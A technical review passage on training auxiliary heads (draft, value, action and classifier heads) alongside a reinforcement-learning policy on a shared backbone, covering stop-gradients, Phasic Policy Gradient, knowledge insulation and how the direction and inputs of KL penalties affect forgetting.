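| Head training | Acceptance length, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Acceptance length, programming | Accuracy, programming |
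|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.65 | 60.7 | 2.59 | 67.4 |
| Joint, cross-entropy | 3.99 | 0.0 | 3.42 | 0.0 |
| Detached, cross-entropy | 3.18 | 65.0 | 3.06 | 66.0 |
| Detached, acceptance-based loss | 3.22 | 65.6 | 3.11 | 66.5 |

Joint training with cross-entropy produced the longest acceptance lengths in both subjects, nearly reaching the maximum of 4 on mathematics, but the model answered no questions correctly on the held-out tests.

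### Near-perfect acceptance from a ruined policy

Acceptance length measures how closely the head's predictions match the policy's, and they can match even when the text is worthless. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the head gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the acceptance rate $\alpha$ is 0.7. Training could raise $\alpha$ to 1 by correcting the head, or by moving the policy to 0.9 and 0.1 without improving the head.

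When the draft head is frozen or detached, only the reward trains the policy. Under joint training, the head's loss also changes the policy, although it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. In the extreme case, a head could perfectly predict a policy that always writes the same token, but that policy would be useless.

He and colleagues don't describe the text that their ruined policy generated, but it had probably become very predictable. An acceptance length of 3.99 means the policy accepted about 99.8% of the drafted tokens at each position, and a one-layer head could hardly match ordinary mathematical reasoning that closely three tokens ahead.

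Rollout speed was not a reliable warning either. On programming, joint training made rollouts 1.94 times as fast as those with the frozen head. On mathematics, it made them about 4% slower despite the longer acceptance length, perhaps because the policy was writing longer answers. A developer who checked only the draft head could mistake the failure for an improvement. The training reward is a more useful warning, and it fell under joint cross-entropy in the experiments by Wang, Chai and colleagues.

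### The correlation and penalty terms

Wang, Chai and colleagues explain the damage with a bound on how much one joint training step improves the expected reward $J(\theta)$. They assume that $J$ is *smooth*, which means that its gradient changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance the weights move. Any step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ then satisfies

$$J(\theta') \ge J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta) \cdot (\theta' - \theta) - \frac{L}{2}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2.$$

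Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the reward and $g_D$ the direction in which the draft objective pushes the shared weights. A joint step with learning rate $\eta$ and draft coefficient $\lambda$ is $\eta(g_R + \lambda g_D)$. Substituting this step into the bound and collecting the terms that contain $\lambda$ gives the draft objective's contribution:

$$\Delta_D = (1 - L\eta)\,s\,c - \frac{L}{2}\,s^2 v^2, \qquad s = \eta\lambda, \quad c = g_R \cdot g_D, \quad v^2 = \|g_D\|^2.$$

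The first term, the correlation term, is the inner-product rule, slightly reduced because the reward gradient can change along the step. The second, the penalty term, is never positive because moving the weights further makes the straight-line approximation less reliable. Detaching the head sets $g_D$ to zero in the backbone, so both terms become zero.

The contribution is positive only if $c$ is positive and the coefficient is small enough:

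$$0 < \lambda < \frac{2(1 - L\eta)\,c}{L\eta\,v^2}.$$

Suppose $L\eta$ is 0.1 and $v^2$ is 1. The limit is then $18c$, so when the inner product $c$ is 0.02, coefficients up to 0.36 help. If $c$ later falls to 0.002, the limit falls to 0.036. A coefficient fixed at 0.1 would help at first but do harm later. The best coefficient is always half the limit, so it falls from 0.18 to 0.018.

"Help" here refers only to the improvement that the bound guarantees. The actual reward can rise even when $\Delta_D$ is negative. Wang, Chai and colleagues say that the bound offers only qualitative guidance, since real networks may not satisfy the smoothness assumption.

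Their claim about cross-entropy is that $c$ averages zero, which leaves only the penalty. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, and let $A_i$ be its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward beats the average for its prompt. For a batch of $B$ answers, they write

$$g_R = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i A_i u_i, \qquad g_D = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i u_i.$$

The inner product of these gradients contains a term $A_i\|u_i\|^2$ for each answer and a term for each pair of different answers. The derivation drops the pair terms because different prompts share little text, and it assumes that an answer's advantage is independent of $\|u_i\|^2$, the squared size of its gradient. The advantages average zero, so under this assumption the remaining terms do too.

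The independence assumption could easily fail. In a batch with one correct answer (advantage 1) and one wrong answer (advantage −1), the two terms cancel if both squared gradients are 1. If the wrong answer is less probable and has a squared gradient of 3, the terms sum to −2, and cross-entropy works against the reward. Dropping the pairs is also questionable, because these algorithms sample several answers to the same prompt. And the formula uses the text head's gradient $u_i$ for the draft head too, although the two heads have different weights and predict different tokens.

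Wang, Chai and colleagues also measured the inner product for cross-entropy during training and found that it stayed near zero. This measurement supports their conclusion better than the derivation does.

### The policy loss and an adaptive coefficient

If cross-entropy fails because it doesn't depend on the reward, one option is to train the draft head on the reward too. The *policy loss* does this by making the head more likely to predict the tokens of well-graded answers and less likely to predict those of poorly graded ones. Its gradient still enters the backbone, but should point in roughly the same direction as the main reward gradient.

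With MiMo-7B-RL and DAPO, this worked at first. After 30 steps, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, was 48.9% with the policy loss and 48.3% with a detached head. By the end of training, it had fallen to 38.9% with the policy loss and 45.3% with the detached head. Wang, Chai and colleagues argue that the two gradients were aligned early in training but not later, while the penalty stayed about the same size.

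Their remedy, Optimal Coefficient Calibration, estimates the best coefficient at every step. Computing the full gradients would be expensive, so it uses the changes in the log-probabilities of sampled tokens instead. If $\delta_R$ and $\delta_D$ are the changes associated with the reward and the draft objective, the coefficient is

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_+ \frac{\delta_R \cdot \delta_D}{\|\delta_D\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$

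The constant $\lambda_+$ replaces the unknown factor that depends on $L$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A step took 8.07 seconds with this method, 8.11 with a detached head and 45.06 with the full gradients.

The adaptive coefficient gave the best average in all three comparisons, but its lead may partly be due to chance. On MiMo-7B-RL with DAPO, it beat the detached head by 2.8 points, and more than half of that came from a 10-point gain on AIME25, another set of 30 problems. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem does not remove the variation between training runs. That variation may be large, because the detached runs in He and colleagues' experiment scored more than 4 points above the frozen one on mathematics, even though the detached loss could not send gradients into the policy.

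The explanation also fits some of the measurements poorly. Wang, Chai and colleagues plot the absolute value of the inner product because the signed value averages close to zero, so the two gradients often opposed each other. The penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, so raising a fixed coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 should make the penalty 100 times larger. When they made this change with the policy loss, average accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.6%.

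When the estimated inner product is negative, the adaptive coefficient is also negative, so the backbone moves against the draft objective. Preventing negative coefficients lowered average accuracy from 61.7% to 60.3%. Wang, Chai and colleagues don't report acceptance lengths, so we can't tell from their results whether the method keeps the draft head accurate. The method is better understood as a way to improve the policy using the draft head than as a way to keep the head stable.

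### Detached training

A detached head keeps learning from the rollouts, but its loss does not change the backbone. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding*, write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{draft}}\big(\phi;\, x,\, \mathrm{sg}(H_\theta(x))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $\phi$ is the draft module's weights, $x$ is the rollouts and $H_\theta(x)$ is the policy's hidden states. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, holds those hidden states constant when the draft loss is differentiated. Many draft heads also share the text head's output layer and the token embedding table. The draft loss can still change those shared weights when the hidden states are detached, so full separation requires blocking its gradients to them as well.

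Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested this method with several kinds of draft module on models of 8 to 122 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reward and accuracy stayed close to those of a run without drafting. Across all the models, acceptance lengths ranged from 2.28 to 5.10, and overall training ran 1.19 to 1.88 times as fast. In the three runs they timed in detail, training the draft module added 6% to 20% to the time for each weight update, much less than it saved on rollouts.

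In *MTP-RL*, by contrast, detaching did not help. The acceptance length was 2.31 with a detached head and 2.32 with a frozen one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the policy shifts too abruptly for a detached head to follow. A simpler explanation is that their head learned too slowly. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ during reinforcement learning, while He and colleagues trained their pretrained heads at a peak rate 100 times higher. Neither group tested this explanation, and they used different models.

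The *MTP-RL* method lets a modified draft loss update the backbone. The loss combines a KL term that pulls the head and the policy together, computed only on answers that score at least as well as average, with ordinary cross-entropy on all answers, weighted by 0.2. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised acceptance length to 2.55. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 76.2%, compared with 76.8% for GRPO without a draft head. On programming problems, it was 83.5%, compared with 82.9%.

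Joint training therefore does not always ruin the policy, even when it includes cross-entropy. *MTP-RL* reports no accuracy for training with cross-entropy alone, so it is unclear whether the KL term protected the policy or whether joint training was less risky with this model and these settings. Detaching avoids the risk and can still produce a good head, so it seems the better default.

He and colleagues improved detached training by changing the head's loss. Cross-entropy treats every draft position alike, but a later token counts only if the policy accepts all the earlier ones. Their loss is instead the negative logarithm of

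$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_1\alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_K,$$

the expected number of accepted draft tokens if the chances at the different positions are independent. They stop the sum at the first rejection, because the tokens after it never become part of the answer. They also train the head on the drafts it actually made. Training on the finished answer would give the later drafting steps inputs that they don't see in use.

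The gain over detached cross-entropy was small with three drafted tokens, as the earlier table shows. With five drafted tokens on MiMo-7B-SFT, acceptance length was 4.04, compared with 3.86 for cross-entropy.

The method can also train a draft head from scratch. He and colleagues added a randomly initialized head to Qwen3-4B and trained it only during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its acceptance length rose from 1.00 to 2.91 in 500 steps, and after step 30 each training step was faster than in the run without a head. The run used 502.8 GPU-hours, compared with 803.9 without drafting and 555.3 with the head they trained beforehand and then froze.

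### Repair after training and the practice of model developers

The last option is to finish reinforcement learning first, then freeze the backbone and train only the head. This can't harm the policy, and the backbone no longer changes while the head is learning from it. But any drafting during reinforcement learning has to use the old head. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) includes a stage like this, which refines only the draft module's weights, for a model that solves operations-research problems.

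Wang, Chai and colleagues report that developers of recent models have avoided joint training during reinforcement learning. They say that the developers of GLM-5 and the coding model Composer 2 detached the draft head, while those of Nemotron 3 Super repaired it afterwards with the main model frozen. They also report that detaching is the recommended approach in two widely used training frameworks, veRL and slime.

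The developers' own reports confirm how they built and used the heads, but give less support for these claims about gradients:

- The post-training chapter of *GLM-5* (2026) describes using the head to speed up rollouts but does not mention detaching it. The developers did freeze another auxiliary module, which selects the earlier tokens that the model attends to, partly because training it could be unstable.
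- According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers first trained new draft layers to match the text head's output distribution. They then trained the layers jointly with the rest of the model during the long-context and SFT phases. Both phases came before reinforcement learning, so this does not conflict with detaching the head later.
- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a head that uses the same weights for every drafting step and reports an average acceptance length of 3.45. For the treatment during reinforcement learning, the second source is He and colleagues, who cite this model as an example of a frozen head. That is consistent with a repair afterwards.

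Wang, Qiu and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained the draft module of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alongside the main model during post-training, instead of waiting until the end.

The data a head trains on affects where it will work, regardless of when it trains. He and colleagues tested each head they had trained from scratch on both mathematics and programming. The head from the mathematics run had an average acceptance length of 2.32 on new mathematics problems but only 1.45 on programming. The head from the programming run reached 2.20 on programming and 1.75 on mathematics. This suggests that a head meant for public use should train on a wider range of text than the rollouts from one reinforcement-learning task. The result does not show that a pretrained head would lose its broader ability, because these heads had no earlier training.

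## Value heads and task heads that share the network

A poor value head can harm the policy, whereas a poor draft head only slows generation, because training uses the value head's estimates of future reward to decide which actions to encourage. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 after the value head predicted 0.3. The advantage, which is the reward minus the prediction, is 0.7, so the update makes the agent's actions more likely. If the head had predicted 1, the advantage would have been zero and the update would not have made those actions more likely.

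*Actor-critic* methods train both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017) is a widely used example. Its objective stops increasing once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set ratio.

### Different information for the actor and the critic

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor's correct choice depends only on whether the current part is defective. A perfect inspector earns the same reward for every part, so the critic can predict the return from just the number of parts left. A hidden state that kept only this number would be enough for the critic, but the actor could not use it to identify defective parts.

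They looked for the same split in real networks by training PPO on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They estimated how much information the hidden state carries about several quantities (the *mutual information*), both in a shared backbone and in two separate networks. The table shows how each separate network differed from the shared one.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
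|---|---|---|
| The current training level | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row matters because an actor that recognizes individual levels can memorize them. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average reward on its training levels and on all levels is at most

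$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}.$$

Here $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information the actor's hidden state $Z_A$ contains about the level, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. Reducing $I(Z_A;L)$ by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%, although the actual gap may be well below it.

The second row is surprising because the separate actor's hidden state holds more information about value, even though no value loss trains that actor. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The critic's estimates determine the advantages, which steer the policy toward situations that contain more information about value. The actor's network extracted about the same share of the available value information as before, but more was available. Separate weights therefore don't fully isolate two outputs when one helps to train the other.

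### What sharing gains and costs

Sharing a backbone between the policy and the critic saves computation and memory. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares critics for OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. A critic with its own transformer reached similar rewards to one on a shared backbone but trained 35% slower and used 83% more memory. *π_RL* (2025) also shares the backbone of its robot policies to save memory.

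Sharing can also improve learning, since features that help predict value may help the policy too. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that PPO did worse on Procgen with separate policy and value networks. But sharing a network forces the developer to choose a weight for each loss, and the two losses can interfere with each other whatever the weights are. It also normally makes both outputs train on the same data for the same number of passes.

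Garcin and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark, where PPO with separate networks beat PPO with a shared network that had four times as many parameters. Tuning may explain part of this disagreement, because Cobbe and colleagues tuned their shared baseline but don't report tuning the separate version. The Procgen results don't settle which design is better for PPO.

### Phasic Policy Gradient

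Cobbe and colleagues designed Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) to share features while limiting the interference. It uses a policy network and a separate value network, and it adds a second value head to the policy network. This extra head exists only to train the policy network's features. Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, PPO's objective trains the policy network while the value network trains separately. The agent collects new data and updates 32 times, storing the states and value targets.
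2. In the auxiliary phase, the stored data trains the extra value head and the policy network's shared layers for six passes. The separate value network gets more training as well.

During the auxiliary phase, the policy network minimizes the joint loss

$$L^{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\big(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - \hat V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\right] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

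The first term is the extra head's error against the value targets. The second, the cloning term, protects the policy during this phase by penalizing any move away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a record of the policy's action probabilities made just before the phase began. The cloning term's weight, $\beta_{\text{clone}}$, was 1. A new record is made before each of these phases, so the policy can still improve in the next policy phase.

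At the default settings, each auxiliary phase trained on about 2.1 million steps of play, and a full run of 100 million steps contained 47 of them. PPG learned faster than the tuned PPO baseline in nearly all of the 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues published the scores only as learning curves, so there is no single figure for the gain.

Separating the phases also showed how much data reuse helped each output. PPO worked best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, one pass was nearly always enough for the policy, while results kept improving with up to about six passes in the auxiliary phase. The extra passes in PPO had probably helped the value function more than the policy.

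The cloning term may not have protected the policy completely. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of policy updates between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32 and found that performance suffered when the phases came too often. They suspect that each auxiliary phase still disturbs the policy. But a phase that follows 2 updates has only a sixteenth as much data as one that follows 32, which could also explain the result. They didn't test PPG without the cloning term, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on that term.

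Later work by Garcin and colleagues gives some support to the explanation based on data. In their experiments, training the actor's features to predict value improved performance only when the batches were large and varied. They argue that training on varied data produces features that work across levels, while training on a small batch makes the network more likely to memorize the levels in it. This would explain why PPG benefits from value training in the policy network, while PPO did better without it in their tests.

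PPG also works with one shared network. This version blocks the value gradient at the last shared layer during the policy phase, then lets it through during the auxiliary phase while keeping the cloning term. It performed almost as well as the two-network version with about half the parameters.

### Blocking the critic's gradient in transformers

In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with TD3, in which a critic scores actions and an actor learns to choose actions with high scores. They compared three designs. In the first, the actor and critic had separate transformers. In the second, the two shared a transformer that both losses updated. The third also used a shared transformer but blocked the critic's gradient, so only the actor's loss trained the shared layers.

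The separate and blocked designs performed similarly, but performance collapsed when both losses updated the shared transformer. The paper's numbered list of designs swaps the descriptions of the two shared versions, but its diagrams, results and practical advice all show that the blocked version is the stable one.

Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflict between the two gradients. They measured only the size of the gradients, which grew to extreme values on a simulated running robot when both losses updated the transformer. This shows that training was unstable, but not that the gradients pointed in opposing directions. Each agent had only three training runs, although three runs are stronger evidence of a total collapse than of a small difference.

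Size alone can cause trouble. *S3AC* (2026) reports that a language model's critic had much larger gradients than its actor, and that a new value head dominated them early in training. For a linear head with weights $w$, hidden state $h$ and target $R$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}e^2$ with error $e = w \cdot h - R$. The gradients are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

A new head has small weights, so its own gradient is large while the one it sends into the backbone is small. Training usually *clips* gradients, shrinking the whole update when its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the head's gradient has length 50, the backbone's has length 0.1 and the limit is 1. Clipping then divides both by about 50, which leaves the backbone with 0.002. A policy gradient in the same clipped update would shrink by the same factor. *S3AC* raises the critic's limit from 1 to 10. It also gives the critic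 five times the actor's learning rate and two passes over each batch to the actor's one. The second pass fits PPG's finding that value training tolerates more data reuse.

### Value heads on language models

Many recent methods for training language models, including GRPO, avoid these problems by having no learned critic. Critics also have a poor record on long reasoning. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a standard PPO critic could detect if a stretch of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. The critic was right about the direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic that fails this test could still be useful for separating easy prompts from hard ones.

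Some developers still put a value head on the policy's backbone. In *CLaaS* (2026), for example, the value head and the policy share an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and use the same learning rate. *ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also shares the backbone but detaches the critic. Its agent navigates dark factories using sound and depth sensors, choosing at each step to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

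ADAPT's actor starts from the language model's scores for the four action words and adds a learned correction that begins at zero, so reinforcement learning starts from exactly the policy that supervised training produced. The critic receives the same hidden state and the fraction of the step limit that remains, because the same surroundings are worth less when little time is left.

Before the policy changes, the critic trains alone for up to 100 updates. This stage ends early if the critic explains more than half the variation in returns three times in a row. Afterwards, a KL penalty keeps the policy near its supervised starting point. The penalty's weight doubles when the divergence exceeds 0.06 and falls by a factor of 1.1 when it is lower. The penalty covers only the four actions, so it doesn't limit changes in anything else the model might write.

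ADAPT reached 90.6% success in unfamiliar factories with no competing noise and 60.0% with noise from nearby machines. Both figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of detaching the critic.

### Affordance and action losses in robot policies

A task head has its own supervised target, such as a label or an arm movement. An and colleagues tested an affordance head, which predicts where a robot's gripper will next touch something. It did the most harm on tasks where success depended on the instruction. The table shows success rates by type of task, in percent.

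| LIBERO tasks | No extra head | Head's loss enters the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Spatial | 98.6 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Long | 85.2 | 88.0 |

An and colleagues argue that the loss damaged the link between instructions and objects. The robot could still recognize and reach an object, but it often failed when it had to work out the task from the instruction alone. In an earlier experiment, success on the goal tasks fell even further, from 94% to below 32%. Each design had only one training run, and the damaged model came from a preliminary version of the setup. The drop of nearly 30 points is probably real, but the gains of 2 or 3 points elsewhere may be noise.

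*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with the head that moves the robot. The work built on π₀, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, where the research was done. π₀ combines a pretrained vision-language backbone with an *action expert*, a smaller set of new weights that turns random noise into smooth arm movements. When the expert's gradients entered the backbone, the robot often ignored its instructions. In one test it picked up trash when told to move a spoon.

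Freezing the backbone was no solution. The pretrained features held too little information about robot control, and the frozen model scored 0% at folding shirts. *Knowledge insulation* keeps the backbone training but changes what it learns from:

- The backbone learns to predict the robot's movements as discrete tokens, using the same next-token loss as for text.
- It also trains on image captions, questions about pictures and other data without robot actions.
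- A stop-gradient blocks the action expert's loss from changing the backbone.

The expert reads the backbone through attention, in which each token collects a weighted mix of information from other tokens. With $b$ for backbone tokens and $a$ for action tokens, the expert collects

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a,$$

where $V$ is the information on offer, $P$ is the attention weights and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. Another stop-gradient covers the backbone's part in computing $P_{ab}$. The two losses then train separate weights, so the developer no longer has to balance them. Driess and colleagues stress that the stop-gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. Otherwise nothing would teach it the features the expert needs.

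Robots using this method followed instructions better than robots using π₀, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The advantage was less clear on DROID, a public robot benchmark, where the method scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π₀ scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

On several tasks, a model without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well if its training included the captions and picture questions. The expert's random starting weights, to which Driess and colleagues attribute the damage, can't fully explain it. The later model π₀.₅ also received a randomly initialized expert whose gradients entered the backbone, yet *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that the model kept its ability to follow instructions better than π₀ did. Its backbone had already been trained on discrete action tokens, so the new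 gradients may have had less to change.

Other developers differ on whether to let the action loss train the backbone. *LabVLA* (2026) adopted knowledge insulation for laboratory robots after finding that the action loss made the backbone's features less reliable. The final model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) lets the action loss train the backbone. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) found little difference in success rate between using a separate action expert (81.1%) and predicting actions with the backbone's own weights (79.6% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 80.7% with a 4-billion-parameter one), though each figure comes from a single run.

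These tests score the robot's actions, so they measure the backbone's other knowledge only indirectly. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls knowledge insulation the clearest controlled result on this question but says there is only thin evidence that web knowledge survives action training. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) turned knowledge questions into instructions for robots. Rephrasing the instructions during training slightly improved results on colors and shapes, but not on emotions or attributes. The paper describes preventing such knowledge loss as an open problem.

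Nearly all of this evidence comes from imitation learning. *TEMPO* (2026) does train a robot policy with reinforcement learning, but it keeps the vision-language backbone frozen, so outputs that depend only on the backbone cannot drift. Freezing the backbone is more practical here than in Driess and colleagues' experiment because *TEMPO* starts from a model that can already control a robot.

### Supervised losses beside a text reward

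The same choice arises when a language model has a classifier or reward head and reinforcement learning trains its text. The head can keep its old weights, train on a detached hidden state, or send its supervised loss into the backbone. A controlled comparison of all three would show whether the loss protects the head and what it costs the text, but such comparisons are hard to find. The nearest examples each answer part of the question:

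- *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) trains one language model to solve problems by reinforcement learning and, at the same time, to judge solutions. It judged them better than a model trained only to solve problems. This shows that the second skill benefits from its own loss, but the comparison can't separate new learning from protection against drift.
- *LaSeR* (2025) adds a squared-error loss to RLVR. The loss trains a score, computed from the probability of one chosen token at the end of the answer, to match the reward. The score can then help rank answers when no checker is available.
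- *GTA* (2025) trains a text classifier that writes a guess as part of its response. A supervised loss trains the guess, and the reward trains the rest. Masks keep each loss to its own tokens, but both losses still change the same weights, so they can still interfere.
- *CLSGen* (2026) has a separate classification head and lets its loss shape the backbone alongside the text loss. Both losses are supervised, so the method involves no reward.

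The closest controlled evidence still comes from draft heads. Wang, Chai and colleagues found that backpropagating a supervised loss into the backbone damaged the policy. A classifier might behave differently because it usually makes one prediction per text, while a draft head trains on every token. The classifier's gradients could therefore be weaker or conflict less with the reward.

Detaching a classifier keeps its loss from affecting the text, but it may not be enough to preserve the classifier. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 2 for spam and 0 for other messages. If reinforcement learning shrinks the 2 to 0.02, a detached head can compensate with a weight 100 times larger. If the number becomes 0 for every message and nothing else in the hidden state marks spam, no head weights can recover the difference. Only a loss that reaches the backbone can counteract that change.

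Developers could test PPG's schedule on text as a compromise. The classifier would train on detached hidden states while the reward trains the policy. Periodically, the classifier's loss would train the backbone while a KL term limited changes to the text output. ZeroHero already alternates phases in a similar way, but it uses them to restore the agent's language, which has no separate head.

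## KL penalties and the inputs on which they are measured

Several methods described so far, including PPG and ADAPT, rely on a KL term. This term protects only the output it compares, and only on the inputs used for the comparison. In language-model training, those inputs usually come from the same task as the reward, so the penalty does not directly measure changes in other skills.

### What the usual penalty compares

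With a reward $R$, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{new}},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{new}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The run draws a prompt $x$ from the current task $\mathcal{T}_{\text{new}}$, and the policy generates an answer. At each position, the policy and the reference model assign probabilities to the next token, given the same preceding text. If the policy gave the sampled token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, that token adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the estimate of the KL divergence. A token lowers the estimate if the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference model did. Over many answers, the average of these log ratios approaches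 the KL divergence. Some methods subtract the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds a version of it to the loss.

The penalty limits how much the policy's text can change on prompts from the current task. It has no term for other prompts, so a model training on mathematics can keep its mathematical style and still get worse at translation. It also has no term for value estimates, drafted tokens or class labels. The KL for the text can stay small while a classifier gets worse, if the classifier depends on features the text head barely uses.

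A KL penalty measured on the current task's inputs also gives old tasks some protection, because the tasks share weights. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the text on those inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that elastic weight consolidation uses the same quadratic penalty. The penalty discourages weight changes that would disturb both the current task and an old one, but it is zero for changes that would disturb only the old task.

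### Direction and inputs

Luo and colleagues argue that a penalty meant to prevent forgetting should control a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{old}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

Luo and colleagues measure the KL penalty on prompts from old tasks and switch the order of the two models. The usual penalty is a *new-to-old* KL (often called reverse KL), which averages over the new policy's answers. They use an *old-to-new* KL (forward KL), which averages over the old model's answers.

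Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and the old model gives each half the time. Training then makes the policy favor A. When the probability of B has fallen to 0.1%, the new-to-old KL is 0.69 nats and the old-to-new KL is 2.76. When it has fallen to one in a million, the new-to-old KL is still 0.69, but the old-to-new KL has risen to 6.2. The new-to-old KL, which is the usual penalty, therefore does little to keep B's probability from falling further once it is already low.

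In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of KL direction while keeping the inputs the same. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on general chat with a reward model scoring the responses. During the chat stage, they computed every KL term only on a set of up to 512 prompts from the mathematics data.

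The table puts their results on a relative scale. For mathematics, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a KL term. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training without a KL term.

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, new-to-old KL | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Mathematics, old-to-new KL | 71 | 73 | 45 |
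| Chat, new-to-old KL | 85 | 102 | 78 |
| Chat, old-to-new KL | 93 | 98 | 102 |

The old-to-new KL preserved much more mathematical ability than the new-to-old KL in the two larger models and slightly more in the smallest. With the new-to-old KL, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 times as much mathematical ability as it did without a penalty. This ratio exaggerates such failures when the loss without a penalty is small, because it divides by that loss. The model also learned less about chat with this penalty, so its training may have become unstable. With the old-to-new KL, it still lost more than half as much mathematical ability as it did without a penalty.

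This experiment shows that the direction of the KL can matter a great deal, but not whether old-task inputs work better than current-task inputs. Testing that would require a run with the same KL on chat prompts, which Wang, Lu and colleagues did not include.

### A bound on forgetting

The argument for old-task inputs rests mainly on a theorem. Let $B$ be the range of possible rewards on the old task and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. Let $\bar{D}$ be the old-to-new KL per token, averaged over old-task prompts and the text that the old model writes for them. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in average reward on the old task is at most

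$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}.$$

The proof has three main steps:

1. The difference in average reward is at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL between the distributions.
3. The KL for a whole answer is the sum of the KLs at each token, which equals $H\bar{D}$.

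Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and answers can be 500 tokens long. A mean KL of 0.0001 nats per token then allows the average reward to fall by up to 0.16. At 0.004 nats per token, this bound reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer limits the fall. The bound is weaker for longer answers. With the 8,192-token limit that Wang, Lu and colleagues used, it reaches 1 at about 0.00024 nats per token.

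For comparison, the policies that He and colleagues trained with draft heads stayed within 0.007 nats per token of the initial model on the current task. A run can have a very small KL and still be far outside the range where the theorem guarantees anything. But a large KL does not mean that the model has lost a skill, since it could have learned to phrase the same correct answers differently.

The theorem supports the choice of inputs more than the choice of KL direction. Total variation distance is symmetric, so the same proof works for the new-to-old KL if it is measured on text that the new policy generates. Neither version works with prompts from the current task unless the tasks are similar enough that behavior on one indicates behavior on the other.

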